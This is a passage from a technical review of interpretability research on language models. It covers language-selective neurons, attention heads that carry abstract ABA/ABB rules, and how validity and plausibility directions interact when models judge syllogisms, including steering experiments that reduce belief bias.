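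The results also changed with the method of selecting neurons. Wu and colleagues re-ranked neurons in nine models by how much more active they were for one language than for the other. Selectivity was then significant for Chinese in seven models and for English in seven. The counts are equal, so the asymmetry is better described as disappearing, although Wu and colleagues say it "flips". By this ranking, at least five of the nine models have both Chinese-selective and English-selective neurons.

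The English results may be weak partly because activation times gradient gives a low score to neurons like the weakly active English ones in Llama 3.1 8B. Wu and colleagues' ablations also can't show whether a "Chinese" neuron responds to the language or only to its script or word order. Twelve test sentences per language are too few for precise estimates in any single model.

### Which claims survive

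The evidence is strongest for a separation between grammar and formal reasoning. Han and colleagues found it in six models from four families, and it held under three kinds of ablation in the one model where they compared methods. The evidence for separate physical and social neurons is weaker, because the effects are small without misleading activations and the localizer studies did not find reliable units for reasoning about other minds.

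Duan and colleagues' result for implicit causality supports only the claim that a few dozen neurons strongly affect which pronoun GPT-2 XL chooses. Showing that those neurons have anything to do with causality would require a cross-task test like the one Han and colleagues used. AlKhamissi and colleagues' result supports only the claim that a small share of residual-stream coordinates is essential for processing text. For Chinese and English, we can safely conclude that some models contain neurons that matter more for one language, but how many models do, and which language's neurons are more selective, depend on how researchers choose the neurons.

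These results don't establish that human-like behaviour comes from particular units, and one experiment is evidence against it. People with *aphasia*, a language impairment that usually follows a brain injury, make characteristic mistakes when they name pictures. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce those mistakes by disturbing units in models that process both images and text. Disturbing random units reproduced the patients' overall pattern of errors just as well as disturbing the same number of units chosen with a localizer. The settings of the disturbance mattered more than which units it affected. This comparison pooled the patients, so the choice of units could still matter for reproducing an individual patient's errors. But a researcher who had disturbed only the localizer's units could easily have attributed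 the human-like errors to those units.

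## Do models contain units that represent abstract rules?

Some attention heads do seem to carry a rule regardless of the words it applies to, at least when the words are random. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for them by giving Llama 3.1 70B prompts made of short lines like these, with a separator between the items:

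- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, …

The right continuation is "ks", because the third item repeats the first in both complete lines. This rule is called ABA. Under the experiment's other rule, ABB, the third item repeats the second. The items are random tokens, and no token appears in more than one line, so the model could not get the answer from anything it had learned about these particular tokens. After two complete examples, the model finished the third line correctly 95% of the time. In 1999, psychologists used sequences like this to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules.

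### Three kinds of head

Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads solve the problem in sequence.

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, work at the last token of each complete line. They compare "iac" with the tokens before it, find the match in first place, and write out something like "same as the first item". Yang and colleagues call this an abstract variable, A.
- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They look back at the last token of each complete line, pick up the variable stored there, and predict that the missing token will also be an A.
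- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use that prediction to find the A of the unfinished line, and bring over "ks".

A symbol abstraction head can compare tokens without passing on their identities if its queries and keys depend on which token is present but its values carry only the token's position in the line. It then finds the repeated token and outputs only that token's position.

If this account is right, the first two groups are structure-sensitive and content-invariant. But the rules are very simple, and in this task the variable A may mean only "copy from the first column".

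### Changing the rule but not the answer

In Studdiford and Lupyan's materials, every structure swap changes the correct answer, so a head that only writes out answers can look structure-sensitive. Yang and colleagues avoided this by reordering the tokens so that two prompts have different rules but the same answer:

| | Original prompt | Rule changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | iac, ilege, iac | ilege, iac, iac | iac, ilege, iac |
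| Line 2 | ptest, yi, ptest | yi, ptest, ptest | ptest, yi, ptest |
| Line 3 | ks, ixe, … | ixe, ks, … | ixe, ks, … |
| Rule | ABA | ABB | ABA |
| Correct answer | ks | ks | ixe |
| Patching a head that carries the rule into the original | | favours "ixe" | no change |
| Patching a head that carries the answer into the original | | no change | favours "ixe" |

Suppose a researcher patches a head's activation from the "rule changed" prompt into the original prompt. The correct answer to both prompts is "ks", so if the head carries the answer, the output doesn't change. If it carries the rule, the model applies ABB to "ks, ixe" and favours "ixe". Since "ixe" isn't the correct answer to either prompt, the head can't have copied it across.

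The "answer changed" prompt instead keeps the original's rule and changes the answer. Patching a head that carries only the rule therefore has no effect, while patching a head that carries the literal token transfers "ixe".

For each patch, Yang and colleagues calculated a mediation score:

$$s = (\ell'_{\text{ixe}} - \ell'_{\text{ks}}) - (\ell_{\text{ixe}} - \ell_{\text{ks}})$$

Here $\ell$ is a logit before the patch and $\ell'$ is the same logit after it. If the patch changes the logit of "ks" from 12 to 11.6 and that of "ixe" from 9 to 9.4, the score is (9.4 − 11.6) − (9 − 12) = 0.8. To find symbol abstraction heads, the researchers changed the rule and patched at the last token of each complete line. To find symbolic induction heads, they made the same change but patched at the end of the prompt. To find retrieval heads, they changed the answer and patched at the end of the prompt.

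Fairly few heads scored clearly above chance, and the three groups appeared across the layers in the predicted order. The strongest symbol abstraction heads scored about 0.5 and the strongest symbolic induction heads about 1. A score of 1 corresponds to multiplying the odds of "ixe" against "ks" by about 2.7, so a single head influences the choice but probably doesn't determine it.

The design is imperfect because changing the rule also reverses the order of the tokens in the last line. Patching a head that always copies the most recent token would therefore have an effect even if the head carried no rule. Patching it from an ABB prompt into an ABA prompt would favour "ks", which gives a negative score, and patching it in the reverse direction would favour "ixe", which gives a positive one. Yang and colleagues averaged over both directions, so these effects should cancel.

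### Where the heads look and what they write

The heads' attention patterns also fit the proposal. At the last token of a complete line, symbol abstraction heads attended mainly to the first token under ABA and to the second under ABB. From the end of the prompt, symbolic induction heads attended to the last tokens of the complete lines, and retrieval heads attended to the token that would be the answer.

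Attention patterns show where a head gets its information, but not what it outputs. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how similar each head's outputs were across prompts in which the same token played different roles. They then correlated these similarities with two idealised patterns, one in which outputs are similar whenever the variable is the same and one in which they are similar whenever the token is the same.

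| | Correlation with the variable pattern | Correlation with the token pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

Symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads mostly represent variables, but their output retains some information about the specific tokens. Part of the output is still invariant. A linear probe that learned to tell ABA from ABB on one set of tokens, using the output of either group, was over 98% accurate on prompts with entirely different tokens. The symbolic induction heads matched the variable pattern less well on problems the model got wrong (0.49) than on those it got right (0.63), which is weak evidence that the model's answers depend on how clearly these heads represent the variable.

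### Removing the heads

Yang and colleagues then ablated heads on 40 new prompts, starting with the highest-scoring head and continuing until they had removed all 5,120. They did this separately for each of the three rankings, and each time the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers, or random heads, they had to remove almost all of the model's heads to get the same result. They conclude that all three groups are necessary for the task.

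Comparing heads within layers is a better control than using random heads alone, because it rules out differences in depth. But the lowest-scoring heads may include many that do very little on any task. Yang and colleagues also didn't test whether the ablation impaired other abilities, so general damage could explain much of the fall, as it could in Studdiford and Lupyan's experiment.

The patching results are harder, but not impossible, to explain by damage. A patch that only weakened the model's preference for "ks" would bring the two logits closer together, which would also give a positive score. A patch that made the model give the other rule's answer would be better evidence.

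### Supplying a rule without examples

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, ran this kind of test in three smaller models. Some prompts had no examples, just two tokens and a blank, so there was no rule to follow. Gemma 2 2B rarely continued these prompts with either token, giving the ABA answer 1% of the time and the ABB answer 8%.

Wessel then patched 16 of the model's 208 heads (seven symbolic induction heads and nine retrieval heads) with their activations from a prompt with ten examples. When the examples followed ABA, the model gave the ABA answer 56% of the time. When they followed ABB, it gave the ABB answer 73% of the time. The prompt receiving the patch was the same in both cases, so the patched activations must have determined the answer. Patching random other heads left the ABA figure below 1%, and patching the retrieval heads alone raised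 it to only 18%. This suggests that the full patch did more than deliver a finished answer, because the retrieval heads should have been enough for that.

Another of Wessel's tests measures content-invariance almost directly. Wessel patched activations from only the symbolic induction heads into prompts with one example, and compared two sources for those activations. One source shared tokens with the prompt, and the other had the same rule but completely different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sources worked about equally well, with 83% accuracy from both on ABA, and 83% and 81% on ABB. On ABA, the source with different tokens had only 69% of the other source's effect in Gemma 2 2B and 52% in Qwen 3 4B. By this measure, the symbolic induction heads are close to content-invariant in Llama and only partly so in the other two models.

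Wessel also tested the order of the stages. Wessel averaged head outputs over many ten-example prompts and summed the averages to get one vector for each rule. Adding a scaled-up copy of the ABA vector to Gemma's residual stream, again with no examples in the prompt, raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With the vector added, accuracy fell to 65% when the seven symbolic induction heads were ablated and to 13% when the nine retrieval heads were ablated. For ABB, accuracy with the vector was 89%. It stayed there without the symbolic induction heads but fell to 29% without the retrieval heads.

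This is roughly what the three-stage account predicts. The vector supplies the rule, so the heads that normally supply it become less important, but the model still needs other heads to apply it. The two ablations remove similar numbers of heads, so the difference in their effects is also some evidence against general damage as the explanation.

With only one example, Gemma answered 17% of ABA prompts correctly, but largely the same rule heads had measurable effects as when it had more examples. Going from one example to ten made those effects up to eight times as large.

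### Other models and real words

Yang and colleagues found all three groups of heads in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 model they tested, but the GPT-2 models had few symbol abstraction heads for ABA and none for ABB. The GPT-2 models also did poorly on the task. This fits the idea that the heads matter for the task, although GPT-2 models are also older and smaller than most of the others.

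Yang and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 70B on verbal analogies, which use words with meanings. The rule was either "give a synonym" or "give an antonym". They again paired prompts that had the same answer under different rules. For example, "idle" is the answer for "lazy" under the synonym rule and for "energetic" under the antonym rule. They found heads of all three kinds, in the same order of layers, but most were not the heads found in the ABA and ABB task. The correlation between scores on the two tasks was only 0.08 for symbol abstraction and 0.36 for symbolic induction.

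Within the analogy task, symbolic induction scores for synonyms and antonyms had a correlation of −0.63, compared with 0.54 for ABA and ABB. Yang and colleagues take the low and negative correlations as a sign that heads specialise in particular relations. But some of these heads may instead carry content, such as the meaning of the last word in the prompt. Patching such a head from the antonym prompt into the synonym prompt would bring over "energetic", which favours "active" over "idle" and so looks like a signal for the antonym rule. Patching it in the other direction would bring over "lazy", which favours "idle" and gives a negative score. A set of such heads would produce a negative correlation without carrying any rule. Averaging the two directions removes this kind of effect when the tokens are random, but Yang and colleagues analysed synonyms and antonyms separately.

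Invariance to tokens doesn't guarantee invariance to other changes either. Symbolic induction scores correlated at 0.86 with a measure of how much a head's average output helps a model carry out a task shown by examples. Opiełka and colleagues used the same kind of measure and found little overlap between the most influential heads and those that represent a relation consistently across formats. A head that represents ABA the same way for any tokens might therefore represent it differently if the same problem were posed as a multiple-choice question.

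### What makes a network learn the rule

A network could also solve these problems without representing a rule. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained networks from scratch to see when they learn a rule. Most had the size and design of GPT-2 small. Each problem had one complete example and two more tokens, and the network had to predict the next token.

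To measure whether a network used an abstract rule, Li and Webb averaged the residual stream at the example's third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. These averages, $\hat{e}_A$ and $\hat{e}_B$, differ in the rule but not in the tokens, because both sets of prompts used the same ones. On a new ABA prompt with fresh tokens, they then changed the residual stream $z$ at the third token of the example, in every layer $\ell$:

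$$z_\ell \leftarrow z_\ell - \hat{e}_{A,\ell} + \hat{e}_{B,\ell}$$

On ABB prompts they did the reverse. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the network then gives the opposite rule's answer. A high flip rate means that the same change switches the rule whatever the tokens are, so the network must use a largely content-invariant representation of the rule.

The flip rate was near 0% for networks trained on 200 different examples and 100% for networks trained on 100,000. The near-0% result isn't very informative, because those networks had memorised their training examples and failed on new ones. Li and Webb therefore also looked for networks that solve new problems without a rule.

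They restricted which tokens could play which role. In the most extreme case, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. The third token of an ABA example is then always an A-type token, so a network can identify the rule without comparing that token with the others. The flip rate fell from 98% when tokens could play either role to near 0% when every token had a fixed role. Accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind stayed near its ceiling throughout.

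Networks trained with fixed roles and a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when Li and Webb swapped the roles, so that A-type tokens appeared as B and vice versa. This is strong evidence that the networks had learned about tokens rather than the relation between them. The flip rates are a little harder to interpret because Li and Webb measured them on prompts with swapped roles. A network that relies on token types presumably already gives the opposite rule's answer on such prompts, so an intervention has few answers left to flip.

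Networks with larger vocabularies handled swapped roles well even when every token had a fixed role in training, perhaps because learning to compare two tokens is easier than learning the roles of thousands. Other results fit this explanation. When tokens could play either role, the flip rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the flip rate from 5% to 95%.

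Li and Webb took these measurements when a network first became accurate, and the results can change with further training. With small vocabularies, the flip rate rose sharply if training continued long after accuracy had levelled off. Results also differed with network size. On a 50-token vocabulary, a network with about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96% when it first became accurate, compared with 0% for one with 86 million. The smaller network may have relied more on the rule because it had less capacity to store facts about individual tokens. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) also reports that a model with only two layers can learn abstract sequence templates.

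A network doesn't need attention to learn the rule. Li and Webb also trained a plain MLP, which has no attention heads and receives all the tokens at once. It reached a flip rate of 100% in all five runs, but needed about 40,000 training steps to master the task, compared with about 20,000 for the transformer. Its flip rate also fell as more tokens had fixed roles. So whether a network learns an abstract rule seems to depend much more on the variety of its training data than on its architecture.

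McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, provide independent support with a different method. They replaced networks' internal representations with vectors calculated from a formula:

$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Each filler has a vector $f_i$ that stays the same whatever role it plays, as role-filler independence requires. Each role has a vector $r_i$, and $\otimes$ combines the two vectors by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ convert the total into the network's own format. The replacement hardly changed the behaviour of MLPs, recurrent networks and transformers trained to manipulate lists, and the formula also fitted seven language models. Editing a role changed behaviour as expected. After the researchers moved "clever" to the object in the representation of "the clever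 doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever.

These experiments are better evidence for abstract representations than for abstract units. Li and Webb's intervention changes the whole residual stream at one position, so the flip rate doesn't show which heads or neurons represent the rule. By patching, they found three symbol abstraction heads in one of their transformers, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. That transformer applied the rule by gradually rotating the representations of the two candidate tokens until the correct one was in the position that determines the output. How the MLP network applies the rule is still unknown.

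### Random tokens and familiar scenes

Studdiford and Lupyan found that content-sensitive heads matter more than structure-sensitive ones for human-like answers about everyday scenes. This is compatible with the evidence for rule heads, because random tokens leave a model with only structure, while familiar scenes also offer content. For example, in the problem where the soup is on the table, a model can use the soup's location or just associate stoves with warmth.

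Li and Webb's networks with fixed roles suggest why a model might rely on content here. They used what they had learned about individual tokens because it nearly always gave the right answer in training. Content is often reliable in ordinary text too, where food usually gets warmer after someone turns on a stove. The comparison is limited because those networks learned only one small task, while a large language model is trained on text in which content is a good guide and text in which it isn't. It may well have learned to use both content and abstract rules.

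The studies also differ in that Yang and colleagues measured how probable the correct answer was after ablation, while Studdiford and Lupyan mainly measured how well the model's responses fit human ones. If structure-sensitive heads favour "colder" in the soup problem and content-sensitive heads favour "warmer", removing the structure-sensitive heads would make the model less accurate, but not necessarily less like people, who often get this kind of problem wrong.

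The division between the two kinds of head may also be too sharp. Yang and colleagues suggest that content effects may arise because a model's symbolic mechanisms are only approximate. The traces of token identity in their rule heads, and the partial transfer between tokens in Gemma and Qwen, are consistent with this. If so, some heads that carry a rule also cause content effects.

None of these studies measured both kinds of head in one model on both kinds of task. Yang and colleagues and the June version of Studdiford and Lupyan's paper both used Gemma 2 27B, so a first step would be to check whether the symbolic induction heads for ABA and ABB also respond to the change from "North of" to "South of". The low correlations between Yang and colleagues' own tasks suggest that many of them won't. In that case, the model may have separate heads for particular kinds of rule rather than a general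 set of rule heads.

A more direct test would put structure and content in conflict within a single prompt. A researcher could give a model two ABB examples made of random tokens, followed by "tick, tock, …". The rule predicts "tock" next, but the familiar phrase continues with "tick". If separate heads perform the two functions, the test should show a double dissociation, with "tick" becoming more likely when the rule heads are ablated and "tock" becoming more likely when the content-sensitive heads are ablated.

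## How do logic and belief interact when a model judges an argument?

Syllogisms are a convenient way to put structure and content in conflict, because researchers can vary the two independently. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, which depends only on its structure. Whether the conclusion is plausible depends on its content. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

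| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The two invalid arguments have the same form, so anyone who accepts the one about roses should also accept the one about mice. People and many language models often accept the rose argument but reject the mouse argument.

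### A circuit for arguments made of letters

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) made an early attempt to find the attention heads behind this kind of reasoning. They gave GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 384 heads, prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and measured the logit of C minus the logit of B. B is the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the expected conclusion.

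To find the relevant heads, they replaced the second B with a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises, and then patched in activations from the original prompt. The results suggest four steps:

1. Some heads repeat the first premise, which favours B.
2. Other heads detect that B has occurred twice, and this information reaches the position of C.
3. A head in layer 11 uses it to lower the score of B.
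4. Later heads carry the result to the end of the prompt, where C overtakes B.

Kim and colleagues tested the circuit by mean ablation. Ablating its heads reduced C's lead over B, so the circuit was necessary. Ablating all the other heads preserved the model's full performance, so the circuit was also sufficient.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. The circuit was still necessary for both believable premises ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal") and unbelievable ones ("All pilots are people. All people are blond"), but it was sufficient only for the believable ones. Changing the subject of the argument, such as "men" or "pilots", should not affect the choice between the other two terms. With letters it had almost no effect, but with words it lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.66. They conclude that extra heads bring in commonsense beliefs, which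 contaminate the circuit.

The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. The subject swap shows that content affects the answer, but not which heads are responsible. The model also did worse without the extra heads, so on balance they must have been helping. If they had only pushed the model towards believable answers, ablating them should have made it easier for the model to conclude that all pilots are blond.

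Whether the circuit performs logical inference is also doubtful. The first premise, "All A are B," also follows from the premises, so the task measures whether the model draws a new conclusion rather than repeating that premise. It can do this just by suppressing a repeated term. On three other valid forms of syllogism, the model preferred the expected term less than 10% of the time. Every argument in the study was valid, so the results can't show how a model tells valid arguments from invalid ones.

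### Measuring the content effect

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) had ten models classify syllogisms as valid or invalid. They built 1,280 syllogisms from all 64 possible pairs of premise types and ten sets of related terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half of the conclusions were plausible. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

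Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect as

$$CE = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(A_{\text{valid, plausible}} - A_{\text{valid, implausible}}\big) + \big(A_{\text{invalid, implausible}} - A_{\text{invalid, plausible}}\big)\Big]$$

where $A$ is accuracy on one kind of argument. A value of 0 means that plausibility makes no difference on average, and a value of 1 means that it fully determines the answer. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 32B:

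| | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 |

For direct answers, the two differences are 1.000 − 0.609 = 0.391 and 0.980 − 0.675 = 0.305, and their average, the content effect, is 0.348. The students whom Evans and colleagues tested in 1983 had a content effect of 0.65 by the same formula, although they judged different arguments.

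The formula compares only arguments with the same validity, which matters when a model favors one answer. Poddar and colleagues instead subtracted accuracy on all arguments where logic and belief conflict from accuracy on all those where they agree. They counted conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so 58 of the 78 conflicting arguments were valid, while 64 of the 82 agreeing arguments were invalid. A model that rejects nearly every argument therefore appears to have a strong belief bias on their measure.

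Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap of the 14 models tested, at 46.9 points, but it accepted only 16% of valid arguments. If it had ignored belief and accepted valid and invalid arguments at the same overall rates, the gap would still have been about 43 points. The four strongest models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were at least 99% accurate, which leaves little room for bias. The mechanisms below come from weaker models, mostly when they answer without reasoning first.

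### Reasoning step by step

In Bertolazzi and colleagues' study, the content effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 when the models answered directly, and from −0.006 to 0.147 when they reasoned step by step. It fell in nine of the ten models and stayed at about 0.06 in Qwen3 32B, where it was already small.

Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, are more pessimistic about step-by-step reasoning. They use a score that multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and those where they conflict:

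$$\text{BPA} = \text{Acc} \times \big(1 - |\text{Acc}_{\text{agree}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{conflict}}|\big)$$

Step-by-step reasoning raised this score from 51 to 82 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 52 to 70 in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 30 to 34 in Mistral 7B.

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies probably comes from Maraia and colleagues' choice of older and smaller models. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 7B, and their accuracies correspond to scores of 44 for direct answers and 76 for step-by-step reasoning, a similar improvement. Smaller models may also skip the reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues had to exclude some prompts for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B because the models mostly answered immediately, despite the instruction to reason.

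When a model does write out its reasoning, the reasoning can contain the same bias. In one example from Maraia and colleagues, the premises are "All cows are mammals" and "Some mammals are not birds", and the conclusion is "No birds are cows". The model called this argument valid on the grounds that a bird isn't a mammal. That is true but isn't in the premises, so the model reasoned correctly from a belief it had added.

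Longer reasoning may also reduce other biases. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that tests how models revise conclusions given new evidence, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Extended thinking reduced this bias in Qwen3 32B.

### Directions for validity and plausibility

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the content effect in the residual stream, rather than in particular heads or neurons. A concept can correspond to a direction in the stream, meaning a pattern of values across many of its coordinates. To find the direction for validity, they took the model's activations at the last token before its answer and calculated

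$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{called valid}} - \mu_{\text{called invalid}}$$

where each $\mu$ is the average over arguments that the model put in that class, whether or not it was right. They did the same for plausibility in a separate task, in which the model judged whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" were true.

The similarity between two directions is their cosine:

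$$\cos(v, p) = \frac{v \cdot p}{\|v\|\,\|p\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 14B, the average similarity between the validity and plausibility directions was between 0.53 and 0.64, with or without step-by-step reasoning, though the paper's text gives the lower end as 0.48. These averages cover only the layers where both directions could reliably change the model's answers.

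Both tasks use similar prompts with two possible answers, so some of the similarity might come from this format rather than the concepts. Bertolazzi and colleagues therefore calculated directions for two control concepts, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is a broader category than another. The second control used the same nouns as the syllogisms. Similarity to the validity direction was between 0.10 and 0.13 for one control and between −0.12 and −0.17 for the other.

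The content effect itself could also create some of the similarity between the directions. If a model tends to call plausible arguments valid, its "valid" group will contain more plausible conclusions, and the difference between the groups will partly reflect plausibility. In Qwen2.5 32B's direct answers, about 67% of the arguments it called valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 38% of those it called invalid. But with step-by-step reasoning the figures were about 53% and 49%, and the directions were still similar, so this can't be the main explanation.

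The controls don't rule out a more general direction for approval. "Valid" and "true" both mean that something is right, while neither "hypernym" nor "hyponym" does. The similar directions were also found in late layers, just before the answer, where the model may be preparing a favourable or unfavourable verdict of any kind. Researchers could test this by asking the model whether sums are correct or sentences are grammatical, then comparing the directions for those judgments with the one for validity. If they were just as similar to validity as the direction for truth is, the overlap would be weak evidence of a specific link between logic and belief.

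The direction is related to behaviour, whatever it represents. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 higher similarity was associated with a content effect about 0.056 higher ($p = 0.017$), after accounting for whether the model reasoned step by step. This evidence is suggestive rather than strong because it comes from only ten models in three families.

Similarity also can't be the whole cause of the content effect, because step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the effect without significantly changing the similarity. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose the model answers "valid" when

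$$L + cB > 0$$

where $L$ is its evidence about the logic, $B$ is its evidence about plausibility, and $c$ reflects how much the directions overlap. If $c = 0.6$ and an implausible conclusion has $B = -2$, belief subtracts 1.2. This reverses the verdict on a valid argument if $L$ is 1, but not if $L$ is 4. Step-by-step reasoning may make $L$ larger while leaving $c$ alone. Consistent with this, Bertolazzi and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning separated the activations for "valid" and "invalid" more clearly, with fewer arguments near the boundary.

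### Steering one judgment with the other

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested whether the directions affect answers by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs. They added the validity direction when the model was going to answer "invalid" and subtracted it when the model was going to answer "valid". This reversed almost every judgment when applied in late layers but had almost no effect in early layers.

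They then applied each direction to the other task. Adding the plausibility direction made models call arguments valid that they would otherwise have called invalid, and subtracting it did the reverse. The validity direction likewise changed judgments about whether statements were true. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where each direction reversed more than 75% of the judgments in the other task. In the tenth, Qwen3 4B, the figure was about 50%.

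This shows that a change along the plausibility direction is enough to change a validity judgment. The result partly follows from the similarity of the two directions, so it isn't independent evidence that belief normally affects judgments this way. If two directions have a cosine of 0.6, adding a vector of length 10 along one also moves the activations by 6 along the other. Moving along the validity direction reverses judgments, so a large enough step along the plausibility direction should too.

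The same caution applies to steering in general. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of a method for finding interpretable features in activations, explains that an intervention can succeed by bypassing the model's natural computation. For example, a vector that directly raises the score of "valid" would reverse judgments even if it plays no part in how the model normally assesses arguments.

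### Vectors that reduce the content effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues next tried to separate logic from belief. They subtracted the average activation on all the plausibility prompts from the average on all the validity prompts, multiplied the result by 1.5 and added it to the residual stream at one layer while the model judged arguments. They chose the scale and layer that worked best, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

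In Qwen2.5 32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on belief. A small content effect isn't evidence of good reasoning by itself, because a model that labeled every argument valid would have a content effect of zero.

In Qwen3 14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure is also the accuracy for step-by-step reasoning in the paper's main table, so it may be a copying error.

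The vector is the same for every argument, so it carries no information about which arguments are valid. It probably works by changing how the later layers process all the arguments, perhaps more as logic problems and less as statements to check against the facts. But the two sets of prompts also differ in length and wording, and the vector includes those differences too.

An earlier attempt used vectors that do depend on the argument. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) subtracted average activations on wrong answers from those on right ones. Adding this vector generally improved accuracy on invalid arguments, while subtracting it improved accuracy on valid ones. For Llama 3.2 3B, neither adding nor subtracting the vector was better than leaving the activations unchanged.

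Valentino and colleagues then chose whether to add or subtract separately for each argument. They found the training arguments with the most similar activations and chose the sign according to whether most of those arguments were valid or invalid. This raised the model's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. But the lookup amounts to a separate validity classifier, and the steering then pushes the model towards the classifier's answer. The improvement therefore shows that the activations contained information about validity, but not that the model had stopped relying on belief.

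### Moving activations towards abstract arguments

Maraia and colleagues paired each of 2,780 English syllogisms with an abstract version, in which "All flowers need water" might become "All X need Y". They then trained small networks, one for each of five or six layers, to convert the model's activation on an ordinary syllogism into one typical of an abstract syllogism.

The method runs the model twice. In the first run, the network for layer $\ell$ takes the activation at the last token and predicts an abstract target, $\hat{a}_\ell$. In the second, it blends this target into the stream at each token $t$ of the argument:

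$$a_{\ell,t} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_t)\, a_{\ell,t} + \alpha_t\, \hat{a}_\ell$$

The weight $\alpha_t$ rises steadily from the beginning of the argument to the end. The best maximum was usually between 0.4 and 0.6, so by the last token about half of the activation came from the target.

Average scores on Maraia and colleagues' measure, which penalises belief bias, rose substantially across the six models they tested:

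| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58.1 | 97.0 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese | 47.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali, Swahili and Telugu | 52.0 | 68.4 |

The small networks were trained only on English, so the improvement in other languages is evidence that they learned something more general than English wording.

Steering raised perplexity on ordinary text by up to 5% at the strengths used in the study, and by more than 10% at strengths of 0.8 and above. It also lowered accuracy on general knowledge tests, with larger losses on factual subjects such as geography and biology than on formal logic and abstract algebra. We would expect this pattern if steering suppresses content. A user could switch it off for factual questions, but many real problems need both facts and logic.

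Removing the effect of content cannot fully explain the gains from steering. If steering only made the later layers process an ordinary argument as if it were abstract, accuracy should be no higher than on abstract arguments. In English, accuracy on ordinary arguments after steering was 4% to 17% higher than that, in relative terms. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, judged 83% of the abstract syllogisms correctly, and about 96% of the ordinary ones after steering.

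The training procedure probably accounts for the difference. Each target came from an abstract argument that the model had judged correctly and whose validity matched that of the ordinary one. Training also pushed the prediction away from an argument with the opposite validity. The networks could therefore learn to detect an argument's validity from the activation and then supply the verdict. In a variant with separate networks for valid and invalid arguments, Maraia and colleagues used the true label to choose between them. Accuracy in the six better-resourced languages was close to 100%, so the networks can impose a verdict almost perfectly once the label is known.

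The test also used the same 24 logical forms as the training data, so the networks may have learned to recognise those forms. Testing them on new forms would help show whether the model has a general representation of validity. Training them without validity labels, using only pairs of ordinary and abstract arguments, would also help. If accuracy then approached but didn't exceed the level on abstract arguments, the removal of content would be a much more convincing explanation.

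### Removing belief without removing logic

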